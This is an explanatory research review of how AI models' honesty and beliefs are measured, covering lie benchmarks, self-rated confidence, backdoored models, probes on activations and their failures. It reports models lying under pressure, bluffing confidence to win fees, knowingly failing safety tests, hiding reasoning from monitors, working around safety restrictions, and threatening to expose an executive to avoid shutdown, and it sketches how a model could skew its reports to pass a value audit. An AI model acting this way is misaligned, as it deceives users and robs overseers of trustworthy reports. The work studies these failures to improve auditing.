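| Model | Honest | Lying | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% |
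| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |

The tiny Llama model has the best score of the four but gave the fewest honest answers. The forum post *Smarter models lie less* criticises the scoring rule for this reason. Testing each scenario only once also misses some lies. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of scenarios when each was run once, but when each was run ten times, it lied at least once in 63.0% of them.

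Scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard now range from about 42% to 96%. Evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a model that scores 96% may have given an openly honest answer only 61% to 71% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests from April 2026, lists scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of tests on seven newer models, two were far more honest than their training compute would predict, while most of the others followed the old pattern in which larger models lie more.

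Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The new model was more likely to follow system prompts to assert conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing. It recognised in its reasoning that the claims were false but wrote them anyway, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

Such a reply is a lie only if the model intends someone to believe it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a modified test that does not count obvious role-play as lying. By that standard, Grok 4.6 was dishonest in 1.90% of cases, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Excluding role-play fits Ren and colleagues' definition of lying, but it means xAI's figures can't be compared with the others.

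### What if the neutral answer is false too?

All these scores assume that the model is sincere in the neutral conversation. Ren and colleagues offer some support for this. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they sent it a follow-up meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking it out of its assigned persona, and checked whether it admitted that its answer was false. Excluding evasive replies, its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time. They also found that models tended to lie less if they ranked honest actions well above dishonest ones in paired comparisons like those Mazeika and colleagues use. That would be surprising if the benchmark were only measuring confusion about the facts.

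But the follow-up, like the neutral question, removes the motive to lie. Agreement between the two is therefore not evidence about a model that has another motive to lie in both conversations. Suppose a developer has trained a model to understate the poverty rate. It will give the same low figure with and without pressure, and MASK will record it as honest but mistaken.

Sufficiently capable models might also tell the truth because they recognise the pressured scenario as a test, a possibility that *Smarter models lie less* raises. Their scores would then be weak evidence of how they behave when they think the situation is real.

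### Rating an answer that is already written

MASK compares what a model says in two conversations, while *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asks the model about the deceptive answer itself. The researchers had three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, give two ratings with each answer. The models rated how likely the answer was to be factually correct, which the researchers call belief, and how firmly they could defend it if challenged, which the researchers call commitment. A sincere speaker's two ratings will usually be close, but a salesman can firmly defend a claim he thinks is false.

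Some prompts told the model to give an incorrect answer. Others put it in a situation with conflicting motives but didn't tell it to deceive. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the tested model's reasoning and answer with the correct response and flagged deception. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators.

When the models were prompted to give a falsehood, their average belief in their deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, on a scale that started at 0.05. Their commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. Adding a demand for maximum certainty to the prompt raised Qwen's average commitment on a set of ethical dilemmas from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

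The pattern was weaker but still present with a neutral prompt, which did not ask for a falsehood. Qwen and GLM rated their deceptive answers 0.22 to 0.49 lower on belief than their other answers, but only 0.02 to 0.18 lower on commitment.

To test whether the models gave low ratings only because they could see the instruction to answer falsely, Asad and colleagues showed each model the question and the finished answer in a fresh conversation, without that instruction. Requested falsehoods still got average ratings of 0.07 to 0.27 on the two larger sets of scenarios. When the original prompt had been neutral, deceptive answers averaged 0.16 to 0.56 and the other answers averaged 0.77 to 0.81.

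Low belief is therefore a useful warning sign of deception. The researchers measured how useful by the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer has a lower rating than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the models weren't asked for falsehoods, belief ratings scored 0.88 and 0.86 on two benchmarks for Qwen, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Commitment ratings were less reliable, scoring 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen. When the researchers also included falsehoods the models had been asked for, the belief score reached 0.99 in the best case, though part of that may come from differences between the prompts.

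Users normally see only how firmly a model defends its answer, while an overseer can also see the model's belief rating. In a blind comparison of pairs of deceptive answers, people said 78% of the time that they would be more likely to follow the one the model defended more firmly.

Training a model to behave badly did not by itself distort its stated beliefs. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which included a confidence rating. With a neutral prompt, Qwen's commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10 on both benchmarks, but its belief in them hardly changed.

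A low rating doesn't show whether an answer was a lie or an honest guess, because a model should also give a low rating to a guess based on little evidence. The test also somewhat favours belief, because the monitor knew the correct answer and mostly flagged false ones. The ratings do show that these models could usually tell that their deceptive answers were false, and would say so when asked.

### Trained falsehoods that look like beliefs

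Asad and colleagues found an exception in models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Other researchers had trained these models to answer yes-or-no factual questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant detail, such as a woman's name or a morning timestamp. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked reliably enough to study, and these produced 877 false answers.

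When the trigger was a woman's name, Gemma 3 27B rated its belief in its false answers at 0.84 on average, and Qwen2.5 72B rated its belief at 0.87. The Qwen model's detection scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, so its ratings were about as useful for detection as random guessing.

The researchers say these models behave as though they believe the falsehoods. But the same models answered correctly without the trigger, and the trigger was still in the conversation when the models rated their own answers. The training may have changed what they believe when the trigger is present, or it may only have taught them to back up the false answer.

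Asking the same question in a new conversation without the trigger would expose the contradiction. But an auditor who doesn't know about the trigger may well copy it into the new conversation. Keeping the wording the same, which helps with a user's remarks, would then hide the contradiction.

### When the report earns the fee

These experiments did not reward a model for giving a false rating. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent whose income depends on the confidence it reports.

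A user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which always works, or pay an AI agent to try, for a fee worth less to her than the effort she would save. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it reports one or the other. It collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or will report whatever gets it the fee. She has to delegate a task to learn whether the agent can do it.

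Suppose a user is deciding whether to do a task herself or delegate it to an agent. The finished task is worth $10 to her, doing it herself takes effort she values at $5, and delegating carries a $2 fee whether or not the agent succeeds. Doing it herself leaves her with $5. If *p* is the agent's chance of success, delegating leaves her with 10 × *p* − 2 dollars on average, which is better only if *p* is above 70%. She therefore needs an honest report of *p* to decide whether to delegate.

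In an equilibrium, each side does the best it can given what the other does. Honest reporting by the fee-seeking agent fails this condition. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would take a high report to mean a good chance of success and blame any failure on bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence in a task it expected to fail, take the fee and keep its reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove the result for a two-round game, under a mild condition that rules out needlessly wasteful equilibria.

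How often the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it claims high confidence every time. If one failure would instead lose it the next fee, and a hard task has a 15% chance of success, then a bluff loses that fee 85% of the time. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task only if the current fee is worth more to it than 85% of the next fee. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks, because if it never did, the user would go back to forgiving failures. The agent may also under-report its confidence, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are in the minority.

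The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that poor self-assessment couldn't explain a false report. They varied the user's trust and the weight on future fees across 100 combinations. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. In 75 of the 100 combinations, it bluffed on at least half of those it would probably fail.

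The model bluffed 72% of the time in situations where, according to the theory, a perfect fee-seeker would always bluff. Its own expectations suggest that it underestimated how often bluffing would work, rather than that it had scruples. The researchers asked what it expected to earn from each report. On average, it put the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at 68%, in situations where she was certain to. When the two reports differed in expected value by the model's own figures, it chose the better one 95% of the time.

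The model looks half-honest when judged against the truth, but when judged against its own stated expectations, it seems to pursue the fee fairly consistently while underestimating how much the user trusts it. The second reading assumes that the model told the researchers its true expectations while it was misleading the user. This is plausible because the fee depended only on what it told the user.

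### Real tasks

Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chance of being right and could report any level of confidence. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and it was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 percentage points to 19.

Its reports also became less informative. Outside the game, its average confidence was 28.5 points higher on questions it got right than on those it got wrong. Inside the game, the difference was 13.9 points. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

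If a model always doubled its odds of success, an auditor who knew this could correct the reports by halving them. But if it reports the same high figure for tasks it will probably fail and tasks it will probably complete, no adjustment to that figure can tell them apart. In the experiment where the model knew its chances, the researchers estimate that its misreporting eliminated 68% of what a user who trusted the reports could have gained by delegating. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model misreported.

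An auditor would have a good chance of noticing this kind of distortion if the model also had to make a decision based on how likely it really was to succeed, such as whether to accept contracts at its own risk, as in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues. Among tasks for which it reported the same high chance of success, the model would accept the easier ones more often, and so fail the sufficiency test.

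Rewarding accuracy might not be enough to stop an agent from misreporting its beliefs. Suppose a quadratic scoring rule pays the agent up to $1 for an accurate report. If the agent has a 15% chance of succeeding at a task but reports 85%, its expected score falls by 0.70², or 49 cents. If the false report also wins it a $2 fee, the agent still comes out ahead. The user also can't calculate a score for tasks she doesn't give the agent, because she never finds out whether it would have succeeded.

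### Asking with and without a stake

The models that Asad and colleagues tested admitted that their false answers were probably false, while the model in the Confidence Game claimed high confidence in tasks it expected to fail. The studies used different models, and rating a finished answer is a different task from forecasting success, but the biggest difference is probably the consequence of the report. In the game, the model lost the fee if it reported low confidence. The models in the other study lost nothing by giving a low rating, because they had already given their deceptive answers and nobody was going to act on the rating.

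Telling a model to sound certain doesn't have the same effect as giving it a stake. When Asad and colleagues told models to report the highest confidence they could justify, the models' belief ratings stayed low. In the game, the incentive came from the fee rather than an instruction.

The mathematics questions provide the cleanest comparison because only the incentive changed, not the model or the kind of question. The model was already overconfident without the incentive, but its reports separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as they did with it.

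An auditor should ask a model for its beliefs in a setting where, as far as the model can tell, nothing depends on the answer. Suppose a hospital shows doctors the model's probability of illness, and a doctor reviews any case where the model is unsure. If training has favoured models that finish cases without a review, the probabilities shown to doctors may be less trustworthy than those the auditor collects separately with the same question.

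The same concern applies to lie detection. Asad and colleagues show that low belief ratings can reveal deceptive answers when nobody is using the ratings to detect deception. If a developer started penalising models for answers they had rated low, training might reward a model either for no longer deceiving people or for rating its deceptive answers higher.

### Reports chosen to make actions look benign

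An audit of a model's values can give the model a reason to misreport its beliefs. Suppose a model treats a missed illness as only three times as bad as an unnecessary test, so it starts testing at a credence of 25%. The auditor tells the model that it will be retrained if the audit shows a ratio below nine. The model can pass without changing its decisions by dividing the odds of illness by three in every report. It then reports 10% when its credence is 25%, and 10% is where a model with a ratio of nine would start testing.

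| Credence it acts on | Probability it reports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | No test |
| 20% | 8% | No test |
| 25% | 10% | Either |
| 40% | 18% | Test |

The auditor sees the model switch at a reported 10% and infers a cost ratio of nine. A model that distorts all its reports this way passes both decision tests, and with care it can also keep the reports coherent. Comparing plain answers, as in MASK, would not help either, because 20% and 8% both mean that the patient is probably healthy.

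A model would need several abilities to do this, and the evidence for them is uneven. The Confidence Game shows that a model will misstate a probability it knows when its role rewards doing so. But the researchers supplied the role and its payoffs, so the result doesn't show that models care how an audit turns out. The arithmetic is easy for models that can reason before answering. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 applied thresholds almost perfectly.

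The model would also have to hide its plan from anyone reading its reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Some evidence also suggests that models can recognise a test and withhold information. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal activations of an early version of Mythos 5.1 in conversations that their monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the model appeared to think an important caveat was missing but still left it out. In others, it appeared to fail a safety test knowingly because it thought the environment was fake. These conversations were selected, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

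Lack of self-knowledge may be a bigger obstacle to misreporting. To choose the right distortion, a model has to know what its decisions imply about its values, and the models Yamin and colleagues tested were poor at judging this. A model that wrongly thinks it already has a ratio of nine will see no need to misreport.

A model could instead try to guess each decision and lower its report for the patients it expects not to test. But it makes the report and the decision in separate windows, so some guesses will be wrong. It will then test some of the sicker patients for whom it gave a low report, and the sufficiency test can detect this as it does other selective lies.

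A uniform distortion avoids that problem only if every copy of the model settles on the same factor without seeing what the others did. The evidence is mixed. When Luo and colleagues had models pick a number in secret, the number often changed from one turn to the next. In the Confidence Game, the model bluffed inconsistently, on some hard tasks but not others. But in tests by Betley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 usually skewed its estimates in favour of a good cause. A habit like that requires no plan or coordination. Developers could produce it by keeping the models whose audits looked good and retraining the rest, without any model intending to deceive them.

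There is little direct evidence that models already do anything this elaborate. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found no long-horizon strategic deception. It did find that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around safety restrictions to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessment.

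None of these experiments measured both a model's reports and its decisions after the model was told that an auditor would combine them to infer its values. An auditor could run such a test fairly simply, by collecting probabilities and decisions under an ordinary prompt and again after announcing that a low inferred cost ratio will lead to retraining. If the announcement lowered the probabilities but didn't change the decisions, that would be good evidence of strategic misreporting. But a model that already suspected an audit under the ordinary prompt would misreport both times, so the auditor would see no difference.

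## Can probes read a model's beliefs more reliably than asking?

A model that suspects every question is part of an audit may misreport its beliefs however the auditor asks. The auditor can instead try to read those beliefs from the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations contain the results of the model's processing so far. A probe is a small classifier that extracts one piece of information from them, such as whether the model takes a sentence to be true.

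### Training a probe

Researchers start with sentences whose truth they know, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". They run each sentence through the model and save the activations from one layer at one token, usually near the end. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the true sentences from the false ones in the formula

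Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where *h* is the list of activations and *w* · *h* is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight. A probe that relies on a weighted sum like this is called linear. It never sees the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the task to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

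A probe output of 0.8 means only that the activations look more like those of the true sentences in the training set than those of the false ones, not that the model's credence is 0.8. To measure the model's credence that a patient is ill, an auditor would have to train a probe on patients, and there is no reliable way to label them. If the labels are the patients' true conditions, the probe learns to predict illness, and it might do so by combining facts in the activations, such as age and blood pressure, into a risk estimate that the model never made. If the labels are the model's own reports, the probe learns to copy those reports, including any constant bias. Neither probe could show by itself that a model reports three times the odds it acts on.

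### What would count as reading a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a probe's readings can meet to varying degrees. The first is accuracy. The readings should be mostly right on questions where the model almost certainly has true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does its tasks well, and inaccurate readings couldn't help explain that success.

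High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe reads beliefs, because on easy questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online or accepted by scientists. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, because the probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in sentences without a "not".

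A probe's readings are coherent if they roughly obey the rules of probability, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations of claims. An auditor can check this without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. However, a probe that detected what most Westerners believe, rather than what the model believes, could also be coherent.

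Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Without it, an auditor could not trust a probe on the questions that matter most, those whose answers nobody knows. The evidence so far is discouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding that the best weights for separating true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about the same cities.

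The last standard is use, which requires the model to rely on the information when it decides what to output. Researchers can test this by altering the activations. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its activations towards representing "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper, the information probably mattered. Use is the most important standard for an auditor inferring values, because information that plays no part in the model's decisions can't be a belief it acts on. It is also the hardest to test, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs, so a researcher who doesn't know a model's aims can't easily predict how its output should change.

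### Knowing the answer in advance

To test whether a probe catches false reports, researchers need cases where they already know that the model believes something other than what it says. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this makes the testing circular, because establishing what the model believes in such cases is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can only include lies that some method has already exposed, and these may be easier to detect than the lies they worry about.

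Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack good examples of deception to test probes on, because apparent deception often has another explanation, such as reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be doing something similar. By contrast, a poker player's bluff depends on what she thinks her opponent will conclude. A probe that detected this kind of planning might miss the reflex, and researchers who had labelled both as deception would wrongly count the miss as an error.

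The model may also be writing fiction. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions about the agent's ramrod-straight posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers or AI engineers.

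A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so under questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, an evaluator who labelled "I am Qwen" a lie would be wrong.

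Smith and colleagues trace these difficulties to the fact that observers know neither a language model's beliefs nor its goals, a problem that an auditor of medical decisions also faces. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior because they know roughly what it wants. In an ordinary conversation, a language model also takes no actions apart from its words, so observers can't compare what it says with what it does. Smith and colleagues therefore see promise in studying agents that act in complex environments.

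Better examples would not guarantee a working probe, because a model's lies may have no internal feature in common. A chess program can use the same tactic repeatedly without representing it anywhere, because it runs a new search for each move. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior with no counterpart in its activations.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

For current models, the clearest evidence of a hidden belief is written reasoning that states it. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, built their test cases on such evidence. They first surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just produce the words.

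They then trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. For each one, they wrote a system prompt describing a secret behaviour, collected the model's answers under that prompt, had another model tidy them up, and trained on the results without the prompt. Some of the organisms invented academic citations, and some deliberately failed maths questions asked in English. Others believed that the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. One of these reasoned that the user was female when asked to translate a sentence into French, and chose feminine endings, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew and should deny it.

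The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief. They also checked that the beliefs carried over to new kinds of question. The models trained to fail at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. Of the models with a belief about gender, the older Qwen model applied it in 60% of new cases and the newer one in 78%.

For comparison, the researchers prompted 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. They tried four detectors on both kinds of lie:

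- a probe that reads the activations over the answer itself
- a probe that reads the activations when the model replies to "did you lie?"
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as replies to 50 unrelated questions
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's reasoning and its answer.

On prompted lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, but the first three did much worse on the trained models. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, lies caught and honest answers cleared. The ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

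| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer still ranked trained lies above honest answers fairly well, even though its classifications were barely better than chance. So part of the problem is the cut-off, which the researchers set so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. An auditor could choose a better cut-off using known lies from the same model, but would rarely have any.

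To separate the effects of the training and the secret, the researchers also gave the system prompt about the user's gender to a Qwen model without this training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on this model, so the training seems to have weakened its signal. Both the probe on the answer and the unrelated questions were still near chance, which suggests that they don't work for this kind of lie.

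The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because it reads the same reasoning the researchers inspected to verify those models' beliefs. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal its hidden beliefs would be harder for the judge to catch. Also, nobody trained any of these models to evade the detectors.

Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe that reads the answer caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in the role-play test.

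They conclude that detectors might still help as one auditing tool among several, but can't support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal".

### Whose belief does a probe read?

Role-play makes it unclear what a probe should report. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) say that a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says that the Earth is flat. They judge lies against the model's default belief, which is what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They reason that a user who reads the falsehood may suffer the same harm whether or not the model was in character.

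The results depend on this definition. If we attributed the belief to the character instead, every label would switch, and a probe that ranked 98% of pairs correctly would rank 98% of them wrongly, even though neither the probe nor the model had changed.

Default belief is the right standard for checking whether users are being told things that the ordinary assistant would deny, but it can be the wrong one for inferring values. Suppose a model would normally put a patient's risk at 20%, but in the role of a reassuring family doctor it acts on a risk of 10% and is equally likely to order a test or not. In that role, it treats a missed diagnosis as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary test, but an auditor who used its default belief would infer that it treats it as only 4 times as bad. Sturgeon and colleagues found that light role-play changed what models said more than the beliefs they reasoned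 from, so a model's default and in-role beliefs may often agree, but more intensive character training could make them differ.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters, including a Ptolemaic astronomer, a phrenologist and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions once in character and once as an assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. One of the researchers reviewed the answers by hand.

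On Llama, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well, with ranking scores of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer came after a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. The score of Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest.

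They suspected that the probes had learned to detect properties that normally accompany truth, and they designed three tests in which each property points the wrong way:

- Likelihood. In a quiz, wrong answers have been earning points and right ones have not, so another wrong answer is the more probable continuation.
- Persona belief. The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, though the prompt leaves it free to give any answer. The true answer contradicts Nora.
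- Compliance. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11], so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

The table gives the ranking scores on Llama for four of the earlier probes and for one that the researchers propose.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
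| True and false facts, in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Proposed probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Llama, only one earlier probe beat chance on the compliance test, and that probe tended to rate false answers as more honest than true ones on two of the other four measures. This is a serious fault for an auditor, because a model that gives a false report when instructed to is complying, so a probe that tracks compliance would tend to rate the report as honest.

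The proposed probe is an ordinary logistic regression. Its advantage comes from its training data, which include plain facts, negated facts, and questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the system prompt says to always answer "No" and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as the honest one. Truth then conflicts with both compliance and likelihood, so the probe can't use either as a shortcut. Its score on the character answers was at least 0.90 on all three models.

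The researchers designed the proposed probe's training to pass the three tests, so its perfect scores on them are less impressive than they look. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The proposed probe also did worst on characters from fictional worlds, such as a British wizard from the Harry Potter books.

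Another gap matters more for auditing. The researchers discarded every question the assistant answered incorrectly, so default belief and truth never differ in their data. A probe that recognised widely accepted facts would do just as well on these data as one that read the model's beliefs. An auditor most needs a probe when a model is sincerely mistaken, because using the true probability would then give the wrong values. A natural next test would use questions that a model consistently gets wrong, to see whether the probe's output matches the model's answers or the facts.

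### Information that a model has but doesn't use

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* compares probe readings with actions in an experiment. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received the whole grid as text at each step. The researchers trained probes to read its position, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. They inferred how much it valued each situation from its moves.

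They then measured the belief–action gap, the value that the agent loses by not making the best move given what the probes read:

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))].

Here *s* is the situation the agent might be in, *a* is the move it made, *T*(*s*, *a*) is where that move would lead, and *g* is the value the agent seems to place on ending up there. E is the average over situations, weighted by the probabilities from the probes. Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is at one spot and a 30% chance that it is at another. Moving left is worth 2 from the first spot and 0 from the second, while moving up is worth 1 from either. Moving left is then worth 1.4 on average and moving up is worth 1, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.4, and one that moves left has no gap, even if it is actually at the second spot.

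Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. Its moves fitted the decoded beliefs better after reasoning, although those beliefs had become vaguer. In new situations, the probe found the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

The vagueness may explain part of the improvement, because averaging over many possible positions makes the moves look more alike and narrows the gap. A broader measure, which also counts what the agent loses by not knowing its position, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The values are also rough, since they predicted 45.2% of the agent's moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

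Three of the agent's mistakes can be identified without such a calculation. Each time, the agent tried to walk into a wall, even though it correctly said the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately about the same grid. These cases were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that the agent can report a fact correctly and still ignore it when acting.

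Activations can also hold information that the model doesn't use. Late in the agent's reasoning, the researchers could tell fairly well from its activations how settled it was on a move (a rank correlation of 0.77). But when they pushed the activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the agent made that move only 3.6% of the time, the same as after a random push. Replacing the whole stretch of activations with one from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best. These results mean that successfully reading information from activations is poor evidence that the agent uses it. They don't prove that the agent ignores it, since other edits might have worked better.

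In one comparison, asking an agent whether there was a wall on each side of it was more accurate than probing for the answer. Across 15 positions, the agent's reports were always right, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the direction and on whether the agent had reasoned yet. But the agent gave its reports in a separate pass, so it may have worked out something it had not considered when it moved.

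### When the probe and the report agree or disagree

How much a probe adds to a report depends on how often it flags dishonest reports and how often it flags honest ones. Suppose an auditor thinks 10% of a model's reports are dishonest. A probe that flags 71% of dishonest reports and 1% of honest ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which is typical for prompted lies. A probe that flags 40% of dishonest reports and 10% of honest ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the highest that any probe reached on the trained models.

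| Balanced accuracy of the probe | Chance of dishonesty if it flags the report | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 89% | 3% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 7% |

If any dishonesty was learned in training, agreement between this weaker probe and the report lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance of dishonesty only from 10% to 7%. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the probe tracks likelihood or compliance, because it will then agree with almost any report that the model's instructions make likely. Agreement is useful evidence of honesty only if the same probe has detected known lies from similar models in similar settings.

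Disagreement is more informative, but it has several possible causes. The report may be false, the probe may have detected something other than belief, or the probe may be reading the assistant's belief while the model acts on a character's. At 31%, the report is still more likely honest than not. The auditor has good reason to investigate but shouldn't replace the reported probability with the probe's and calculate a new cost ratio.

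A model's decisions can help show whether a probe reads its beliefs more reliably than asking does. Among patients for whom the model reported a 20% chance of illness, researchers can check whether it orders more tests for those with higher probe readings. If it does, its decisions reflect something that its stated probability leaves out, and the probe has helped to find it. If it doesn't, the probe may be detecting information that the model never uses.

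As in the sufficiency test, the auditor should compare patients of similar age, because the probe may mainly read age and the model's values may depend on age. A more direct check would be to alter the activations and see whether the decisions change.

These studies didn't test any of their lie detectors on misstated probabilities. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones might not flag a model that gives a probability of 20% but acts as if it were 2%.

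## Can an auditor set a model's beliefs instead of asking for them?

Reports and probes are ways to find out what a model already believes. An experimenter can instead train a belief into a model and see whether its choices change. This takes far more work than asking, but unlike sorting a model's runs by its stated beliefs, it can show that a belief causes a choice.

### Sorting runs by what the model says

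Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Many models threatened to expose him. To see whether models behaved differently when they thought the situation was a test, the researchers added an instruction to Claude Opus 4's system prompt to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before proceeding.

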